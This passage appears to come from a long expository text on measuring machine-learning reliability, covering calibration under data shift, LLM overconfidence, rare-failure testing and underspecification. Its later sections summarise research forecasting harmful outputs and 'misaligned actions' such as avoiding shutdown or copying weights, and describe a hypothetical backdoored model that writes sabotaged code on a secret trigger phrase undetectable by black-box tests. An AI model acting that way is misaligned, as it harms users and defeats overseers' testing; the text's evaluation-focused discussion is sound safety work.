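| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the damage increased, and good calibration on clean images did not usually predict good calibration on damaged ones. Ensembles degraded least. Networks with twice as many filters did not match them, so the advantage probably came from combining different networks rather than from size.

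Tests on other data gave similar results. Temperature scaling worsened calibration under shift for a network that predicts clicks on advertisements. In another test, classifiers trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria also received sequences from 60 classes absent from their training data. Even with the best method, predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct less than 65% of the time.

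A fixed temperature fails when the inputs change because it was set to match confidence to accuracy on the calibration images. If blur then lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% but average confidence only from 90% to 85%, average confidence exceeds accuracy by 25 points at the same temperature.

Hekler and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer classifiers and found, surprisingly, that the ECE of the three recent designs fell as the damage increased. The damage lowered accuracy more than confidence, as usual, but these networks had started out underconfident, so the two errors partly cancelled. Temperature scaling removed the initial underconfidence, so this cancellation was lost. For EVA, one of the recent designs, it raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of damage and by 0.034 at the fifth. A user who doesn't know how severe the damage is therefore can't tell whether to trust the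 network with or without temperature scaling.

Blur and noise added by a program may be a poor stand-in for real changes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with mostly natural shifts, including mammograms from a different scanner and chest X-rays from a different hospital. Their results offer some practical help:

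- Networks adapted from large models that others had already trained on broad image collections were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch.
- Ensembles of only three networks were better calibrated than their members. It worked best to apply temperature scaling to each member before averaging.
- For a single network, it helped to add a small number of unrelated images, pictures of textures, to the calibration set. About one for every ten ordinary images was enough.
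- More elaborate methods designed for shifted data were not reliably better than simple ones.

The texture images probably help by pushing the repair towards lower confidence in general. That would also explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse, a trade-off that Roschewitz and colleagues observed on several tasks. A hospital would have to decide in advance how much accuracy in its confidence percentages on familiar images to give up for protection against a change in its images that may not happen.

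Studies from 2026 have not overturned the finding that calibration worsens when the inputs change. In *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026), calibration error rose steadily with the damage to CIFAR-100 images for every method, including the new one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 networks that process satellite images. All of them degraded, and by the third level of damage, their ranking on clean images gave little indication of their ranking on damaged ones, so a buyer who picks the best network on clean images may pick the wrong one. Networks trained specifically on satellite images became more overconfident than those trained on ordinary photographs. For networks that predict measurements, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) found that after a severe shift, deep ensembles still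 gave wider ranges where their errors were larger. It leaves open whether rescaling those ranges with data from before the shift would restore their coverage.

### Confidence far from the data

As the discussion of softmax mentioned, many networks become more confident far from their training data because their raw scores change linearly there. A tiny network with one input x shows how this comes about. Its units are ReLUs, for which the output r(u) is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise, and the gap between its raw scores for disease and no disease is

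gap = r(x) − 2r(x − 1) + 1.5r(x − 3).

The graph of this function consists of straight pieces with bends at x = 0, 1 and 3. Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 5. Over that range, the gap stays between −1 and 1, and the probability of disease stays between 27% and 73%. The graph has no bends after x = 3, so the gap keeps rising by 0.5 per unit. At x = 25 the gap is 10, and the network outputs 99.995% for disease, although no training input is near 25. With a temperature of 2, it reaches the same percentage at x = 45.

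A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear in each. If someone multiplies an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there the class scores change linearly with the multiplier. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the network's confidence then almost always approaches 100%. One remedy, from *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), is to add an extra class whose score outgrows all the others far from the data.

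The theorem has limited relevance to images, because brightness has a maximum and a scan therefore can't be multiplied indefinitely. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence on such inputs cannot become arbitrarily high. It can still be high enough to mislead. When Ovadia and colleagues gave letters to networks trained only on handwritten digits, most methods classified them as digits with high confidence. Hein and colleagues reduced the problem for images by also training the network to give low confidence on inputs far from the training data.

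### Confident errors close to the data

A network can make a confident error even on an input close to its training data. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong. For example, a network may classify a scan correctly with 99% confidence, then misclassify an altered copy with the same confidence, even though the two may look identical.

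Part of the explanation is that an image contains many numbers, 262,144 for a scan of 512 × 512 points. Suppose that near a particular scan the network is roughly linear, and that each point affects the gap between the raw scores with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. If every point changes by a thousandth of the full brightness range, always in the direction that favours disease, the gap moves by about 13, which turns 99.9% confidence in "no disease" into 99.8% confidence in "disease". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the gap by only about 0.03.

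Randomly chosen test scans, even noisy ones, will therefore almost never include such a case. The reliability diagram can be perfect even if every scan the network gets right has a nearly identical version that it gets confidently wrong. Calibration describes averages over the inputs that people happen to draw, so it doesn't cover inputs that an attacker chooses deliberately.

### How well calibrated are language models?

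People can measure a language model's confidence from the probabilities it computes for its tokens or from the percentage it writes when asked how sure it is. Most recent studies of commercial chatbots use the written percentage.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) reports a preregistered study of commercial models, with the analysis fixed in advance. Confidence exceeded accuracy on average, but the models were most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. This happens when confidence varies less than accuracy. A model that always writes "80%" is overconfident by 30 points on a test where it gets half the answers right and underconfident by 15 points on one where it gets 95% right. Good average calibration on a mixed benchmark therefore gives little assurance that a model will be well calibrated on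 a harder task.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models 200 private questions and scored them with the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating the true odds of being right. Two models scored better than the human tester. Larger models and longer reasoning generally did better, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

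*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of overconfidence. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra selected 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of being able to prove or disprove. Its mean stated probability of success was 61.7%, but its actual success rate was 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351. Giving every conjecture a 10.3% chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.09. The selection probably made the gap larger, since a model that picks the problems it rates most highly will tend to pick those it overrates. But users rely on this same kind of selection when they ask a model which tasks it can handle.

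Training explains part of the overconfidence. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in text, using the logarithmic score. Because that score is proper, the base model tends to have well-calibrated token probabilities. Developers then train the model to follow instructions, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model whose best answer is right 70% of the time gets the most reward on average by giving that answer every time. Its probability for the answer then approaches 100% while its accuracy stays at 70%. Rewards based on people's ratings also encourage overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that the models that stand in for human raters often score confident answers higher, whether or not the answers are correct.

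Two experiments on Alibaba's open Qwen models support this account. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started with Qwen3 models already trained with reinforcement learning. After additional training on examples of correct answers, the average ECE was 0.034 and the AUROC 0.879. After more reinforcement learning, both were worse, at 0.135 and 0.809. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained a small Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics problems with different rewards. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence, while rewards based on the Brier score produced good calibration. Reinforcement learning can therefore avoid overconfidence, at least in small models and on the kind of problem used in training.

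Post-training can also make answers depend more on wording. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of the 2023 model Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrases of a question than the base version. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. A written percentage may not reflect the best information in the network. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the models' internal activations that was almost unrelated to the confidence they wrote. Adjusting the written confidence to match the signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold, but the adjustment requires access to the network's internals.

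A calibrated model could decline to answer when its confidence is low, but most benchmarks discourage this. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that "I don't know" usually scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2, so developers who train models for high scores also train them to guess. If a wrong answer lost three points and a right one gained one, guessing would raise the expected score only above 75% confidence. This rule would reward a model for abstaining below that threshold, but it works only if the model's confidence is accurate.

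### The check needs the labels that are missing

All these measurements compare the network's outputs with correct answers, or labels. To check whether its 80% predictions are right 80% of the time at the second hospital, someone has to diagnose a sample of that hospital's scans by other means. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, note that the usual estimates of calibration error assume such labels, which are often unavailable once a network is in use.

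The network's average confidence on the new scans can substitute for a measurement of its accuracy only if the network is calibrated on those scans, which is in doubt. If it is calibrated, an average confidence of 85% means an accuracy of about 85%. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a study by Guillory and colleagues in which confidence-based estimates of accuracy became less reliable under natural shifts.

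Unlabelled scans alone can't resolve the doubt. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that without assumptions about the kind of shift, nobody can estimate accuracy on the new data from them. Calibration has the same problem, as a small example shows. At the first hospital, half the scans show a bright spot. Of these patients 80% are ill, compared with 20% of the others, and the network outputs exactly these percentages. At the second hospital, 68% of the scans show a spot. There are at least two possible explanations:

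1. Spots are more common there, but they mean the same thing. Of the patients with a spot, 80% are ill, and the network is still perfectly calibrated.
2. The disease is more common there, and affects 80% of patients instead of 50%. Sick and healthy patients each produce spots as often as before. Then 94% of patients with a spot are ill, and so are 50% of those without one, so the network's 80% and 20% are both too low as probabilities of disease. The average gap is 19 points. (The ECE as defined above would be zero, because every output has 80% confidence and 80% of the answers are still right.)

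The unlabelled scans are identical in both cases, so the hospital can't tell from them which explanation is right. If it knows from another source that the second is right, and only the frequency of disease has changed, it can use Popordanoska and colleagues' method, which reweights the old labelled scans to match the new frequency and estimates the calibration error from those.

Labels from a few hundred of the second hospital's patients would show whether the error bars hold there and let the hospital choose a new temperature. Even researchers run short of cases for rarer conditions. One of the engineering benchmark's data sets, on concrete, had only about eight data points per run under severe shift. There are no labelled scans to collect for a scanner that has not been built yet or a disease that has not yet appeared.

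## How rare a failure can testing rule out?

Some failures are so serious that even one in a million uses is too many, and a test of ordinary size will usually contain none of them. Suppose the hospital most fears that the network will label a scan with a large, obvious tumour as clear, and this happened on none of the 2,000 test scans. The usual formula for the standard error then gives zero, as it did for the model that answered all 20 questions correctly, so the hospital needs another way to work out how common the failure could still be.

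### The rule of three

If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n tests produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the hospital, the bound is 3/2,000, or about one scan in 670. One failure among the 2,000 scans would have raised the bound to about 4.7/2,000, and two would have raised it to 6.3/2,000.

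A small bound on the failure rate can still allow many failures. If a chatbot passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.0003. At a billion uses a day, that is up to 300,000 failures daily. The true number may be zero, but these tests can't establish that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, testers would need three billion tests without a failure. The tests would also have to be independent draws from the prompts people actually send, and someone would have to notice every failure.

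### One failure in a billion hours

Safety engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a target for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The target officially excluded software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini considered unreasonable.

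By the rule of three, a demonstration would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. On average, such a system would run for 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

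Repairing faults during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If later repairs had continued this trend, 23 repairs in total would have been enough to reach the aircraft target, but testers would have needed about 340,000 years just to find the 23rd fault. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini mention large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A test will almost never reveal a given fault that rare, but with 5,000 copies in use, the fault will cause an error about once a year.

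Systems that people use rarely and can test quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives an expected test time of 1.3 years for the same target. A scan-reading network is a little like this, because it can process scans much faster than patients arrive. But someone must check whether each output is right, and the hospital doesn't have billions of scans with known diagnoses.

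Littlewood and Strigini also asked how long a system that has not yet failed is likely to continue without failing. Suppose that before the test we treat all failure rates λ as equally plausible. The probability of t₀ hours without failure is exp(−λt₀), so after such a period high rates become less plausible in that proportion. Averaging over the rates that remain gives

probability of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

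After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. The chance is 50% only for a period as long as the one already observed, so a system must run for a billion hours without a failure before it has a 50% chance of running for another billion without one.

Someone who starts with a stronger belief than this can end with a stronger one, but needs grounds for the initial belief. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, after testing it for only a thousand, must essentially have believed this from the start. A developer's good record helps only a little. If all n systems produced by a method have succeeded, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that the next system will also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes,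 there is still an 8% chance that the next system will not succeed.

Engineers can build confidence in a mechanical product by testing it under more stress than it will meet in use. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 50. Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody can rely on this kind of inference for software, because software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress.

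These limits don't rule out very reliable software. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but people knew this only because so many switches had been in use. Later work on safety-critical software has kept the main conclusion. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but not at a level low enough for aircraft electronics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability this way.

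### How far must a driverless car drive?

Cars have a less demanding target than aircraft, because human drivers have many more accidents. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated how far driverless cars must travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

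A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than only bound it, researchers would have to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so some four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries.

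Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has almost reached the first distance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires that distance to be driven without a death. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes one death in the federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car struck and killed them. The human rate counts deaths regardless of blame, so this death belongs in the comparison.

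With one death, the upper bound is about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. Any other deaths since Waymo's records began in 2019 would raise it. Human drivers would average about three deaths over this distance, and would have one or none about a fifth of the time. According to Clubic, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At its recent pace of 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion miles.

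The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) gives Waymo's figures as 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres, compared with 2.34 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Waymo had roughly 180 such crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, so the sampling error on its rate is only about ±15%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reported reduction is 95%, based on about three crashes where 58 would have been expected. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

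Systematic errors matter more here than sampling errors. Waymo calculates the human rate itself and corrects it by 32% because people don't report every minor crash. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be around three-quarters. The comparison covers only some cities, with almost no snow, and can't allow for every difference, such as the time of day. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, also found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. For all crashes, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates per million miles of 1.28 for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

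Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that totals like these can play down unusual cases (Infobae, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026). In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways in several cities to fix how its service dealt with freeway construction sites. The injury comparison could not have revealed this problem because it leaves out freeways.

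Nobody could have collected 271 million driverless miles without first putting the cars into service. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that widespread use would produce more miles and faster improvements in safety. But improvements change the system that the earlier miles tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make software, so miles driven before an update count fully as evidence only if the update did no harm.

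### Searching for failures

Testers can search for a failure instead of waiting for one to turn up. They might try thousands of variations of an input and keep changing those that bring the network closest to failing. This can prove that a failure exists, but it doesn't show how often the failure will happen in use. If the search finds nothing, there may still be a failure, because the testers may have varied the wrong thing.

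Importance sampling turns a targeted search into an estimate of frequency. Testers deliberately include too many risky cases, then give each result a weight to correct for this:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) × p(x)/q(x),

where p(x) is how common the case x is in use and q(x) is how common it is in the test. Suppose that one scan in 10,000 shows a metal implant, and that the network fails on 10% of those scans and on no others. Its failure rate is then one in 100,000. An ordinary test of 2,000 scans would probably include no implants. If the hospital instead tests 1,000 scans with implants and 1,000 without, it will see about 100 failures, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/2,000, which is one in 100,000. An ordinary test would need about ten million scans to produce as many failures.

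Importance sampling can precisely measure the risk from implants, but the hospital has to know that implants are a risk and how common they are. The method doesn't rule out dangers the hospital hasn't suspected. For all other scans, the hospital's evidence is 1,000 scans without a failure, and the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 0.3% on them, which is 300 times the estimate.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, automate the search for risky cases. One of their examples is a network that detects runways in images from an approaching aircraft. A simulator produces an image for any chosen distance and angle of approach, and the network either finds the runway or misses it. A Gaussian process, which treats nearby points as similar, then predicts the chance of failure for all the combinations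 that nobody has tested. The program chooses further tests in three ways:

1. It explores combinations that are common in use and about which the model is uncertain.
2. It tests along the predicted boundary between success and failure.
3. It draws likely cases from the regions where the model predicts failure.

The final estimate comes from importance sampling on the model, which takes far less computing to run than the simulator. Moss and colleagues report more accurate estimates from orders of magnitude fewer tests. At the time of their paper, the method was supplementing the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

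The saving depends on the assumption that similar inputs have similar results. If the network misses the runway only in a very narrow range of angles, and no test falls in or near that range, the model will predict success there. The search also covers only the two quantities the designers chose to vary. If fresh paint on the runway makes the network fail, tests of distance and angle won't reveal it unless the simulator includes fresh paint.

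### Forecasting from the worst cases

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to forecast failures in much heavier use. A prompt that a language model safely refuses once might produce a harmful answer on another try. The paper therefore measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Prompts with probabilities of one in a million and one in a hundred would probably both look safe after a single answer, but the second is far more dangerous.

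In the main experiments, the unwanted behaviour was giving information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. Jones and colleagues usually used the tested model's token probabilities to calculate the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and counted how many contained the key word.

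The forecast then takes three steps.

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of prompts with at least that score.
3. Extend the line to a larger n and convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line in ψ means that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60.

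The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the line is approximately straight at the far end.

They based most forecasts on 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000, or in some cases 500,000, so the forecasts covered up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they were based on. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which they call the log-normal method. The table converts their average errors into factors, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low. "Misaligned actions" are answers to multiple-choice questions in which the model seeks power, avoids being shut down or moves its own weights elsewhere.

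| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: probability for the worst prompt | 47 | 235 |
| Dangerous substances: share of prompts above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous substances: chance of at least one harmful output | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned actions: probability for the worst prompt | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions: share of prompts above 50% | 11 | 12,500 |

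The line is clearly the better method, but its average error is still large, at a factor of 47, because of a minority of very bad forecasts. In that experiment, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the others must have been wrong by a factor of several thousand to raise the average that much. Most of these errors concern tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The line's forecast for the worst prompt was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

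The forecast rests on only ten scores and varies with the prompts that happen to be in the test. Jones and colleagues also assume that prompts in use come from the same source as those in the test, although real attackers adapt to the model. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts but could not check this, because checking would require running that many prompts.

### Failures with a specific trigger

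The forecast works when ordinary prompts already produce the unwanted behaviour with a small probability, and somewhat worse prompts produce it with a somewhat larger one. Some failures don't build up gradually like this. Suppose someone has secretly trained a model to write sabotaged code whenever a prompt contains a certain eight-word phrase, and to behave normally otherwise. A prompt with only seven of the words may produce good code.

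If one prompt in ten million contains the phrase, a test of 1,000 prompts will miss it 99.99% of the time. The ten highest scores will then be the same as for a model without the trigger, so the line and the forecast will be the same too. Extreme value theory doesn't prevent this, because it describes the far end of the distribution, which a test without the trigger hasn't reached. At a billion prompts a day, the model would still write sabotaged code 100 times a day.

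The other black-box methods have the same difficulty. Importance sampling works only if the tester has a reason to include the phrase, and a Gaussian process would predict normal behaviour from the normal prompts around it. A search has no partial failures to guide it, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10³² possible eight-word phrases. Some methods estimate rare failures from a network's weights or activations, but a black-box tester can't use them. Littlewood and Strigini describe ordinary software faults that also depend on one particular combination of events, so the problem can arise without a planted trigger. The rule of three remains valid because it doesn't assume a smooth tail, but after 1,000 clean prompts it only limits the failure rate to 0.3%, which is 30,000 times the rate of this trigger.

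## Why can networks with the same test results behave differently elsewhere?

A test covers a finite number of inputs, and networks that give the same answers on all of them can behave differently on others. For example, a language model with a secret trigger can give the same answers throughout a test as one without. Networks can also differ outside the test when nobody has planted anything in them.

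### What a finite test leaves open

Suppose a toy network receives ten yes-or-no facts about a scan and outputs "disease" or "no disease". There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. Someone tests 1,000 of them, and the network gets them all right. It could still give either output on each of the remaining 24, so 2²⁴ (about 17 million) different functions would pass the same test, and only one of them is right on every input.

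Real inputs are usually too numerous to test them all. For example, the number of possible scans with 512 × 512 points and 256 levels of brightness has more than 600,000 digits. Sifakis (2023) points out in *Testing System Intelligence* that testing can refute a claim about all inputs, by finding a case that violates it, but can't establish one. The exception is a system with no memory and few enough possible inputs to try them all. Philosophers call the general problem underdetermination.

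If the hospital draws its test scans at random from a population, the confidence interval for the error rate on that population is still valid, whatever function the network computes. And if two networks agree on all 2,000 random scans, then by the rule of three they probably disagree on less than 0.15% of that population.

The kinds of scan in that 0.15% may be much more common elsewhere. Suppose two networks differ only on scans with inverted colours, where air looks white, and one in 10,000 scans at the first hospital is inverted. A random test of 2,000 scans from that hospital has an 82% chance of including no inverted scans. If half of the second hospital's scans are inverted, the two networks could disagree on half of its patients.

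There is a limit to the damage if the two populations are similar. Suppose no kind of scan is more than k times as common at the second hospital as at the first, and that a given scan would have the same diagnosis at both. Then

error rate at the second hospital ≤ k × error rate at the first.

With k = 3, a true error rate of 5% can rise to at most 15%, and only if all the errors are on scans that have become three times as common. For the inverted scans, k is 5,000, so the bound is useless. If the second hospital has a kind of scan that the first never sees, there is no bound.

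### Does training find the right function anyway?

Most of the 17 million functions in the toy example are erratic, and training doesn't choose among them at random. It usually starts from small weights and changes them gradually, which favours simple functions that treat similar inputs alike. This is a good reply to the bare argument. A function chosen at random would get, on average, only 12 of the 24 untested inputs right. Trained networks do far better than chance on new data, so training must favour functions that suit the real world.

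But the simplest function that fits the data may not be the right one. In the earlier toy network, score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the two features were equal in every training scan. Suppose x₁ is the size of a shadow on the lung and x₂ is the brightness of a metal marker in the corner of the image. The right weights are 1 and 0, but training that starts from zero gives 0.5 and 0.5, because this is the smallest pair of weights that fits. At a hospital that doesn't use the marker, every score will be half what it should be. A marker is also easier to detect than a faint shadow, so a preference for simple functions can favour the marker over the shadow.

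A preference for small weights does not always lead to a single function either. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) analysed a simple model with a random, fixed first layer and a last layer trained to fit the data with the smallest possible weights. Models with different random first layers can do equally well on familiar data but behave differently when the inputs change.

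### Fifty networks from one procedure

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. To find out how much such networks differ elsewhere, they trained groups of networks with the same data, code and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They then compared the networks on stress tests, sets of inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness.

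One group contained 50 image classifiers trained from scratch on ImageNet. Another contained 30 classifiers adapted from a single large network already trained on a much bigger collection of images. The table gives each group's average accuracy and the standard deviation between networks.

| Test images | Trained from scratch | Adapted from a large network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
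| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Household objects in unusual positions | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The 50 networks were so close in accuracy on ordinary photographs that a buyer would have no reason to prefer one to another. On pixelated photographs, the spread in their accuracy was more than 20 times as large. If those accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would typically be about 11 percentage points apart. The adapted networks were more accurate on every test, but their spread on low-contrast images was still about 20 times their spread on ordinary ones.

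The last row shows a different problem. The networks trained from scratch all lost almost the same amount of accuracy on the oddly placed objects, about 50 points. Retraining with new seeds and comparing the results would not have revealed this weakness, just as an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that detect eye disease in retinal images, when they tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. They also found it in language models, where networks with similar scores relied on stereotypes about gender and occupation to different degrees. A stress test result therefore applies only to the network tested. Another network trained by the same procedure may do better or worse, and neither result covers weaknesses that nobody thought to test for.

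### Networks that recognised the hospital

The metal marker in the toy example comes from a real case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept a third system, in Indiana, for testing. They measured performance with the AUC (short for AUROC), here the chance that an X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher output than one without it.

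A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospital systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Much of the higher score came from telling the two systems apart. The labels showed pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone would give an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each system separately, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so the lower score in Indiana doesn't mean it had become worse at recognising pneumonia.

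Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that contribute most to an output, highlighted the corners, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network could also identify the system without the token. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the system with at least 95% certainty.

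This showed that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
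|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing the hospital gave no information about pneumonia, the network did about equally well in both tests. The more informative the hospital was, the better the network did on the familiar systems and the worse it did in Indiana. The decline in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals extend nearly 0.1 on each side. But the worst design would clearly have scored highest on an internal test.

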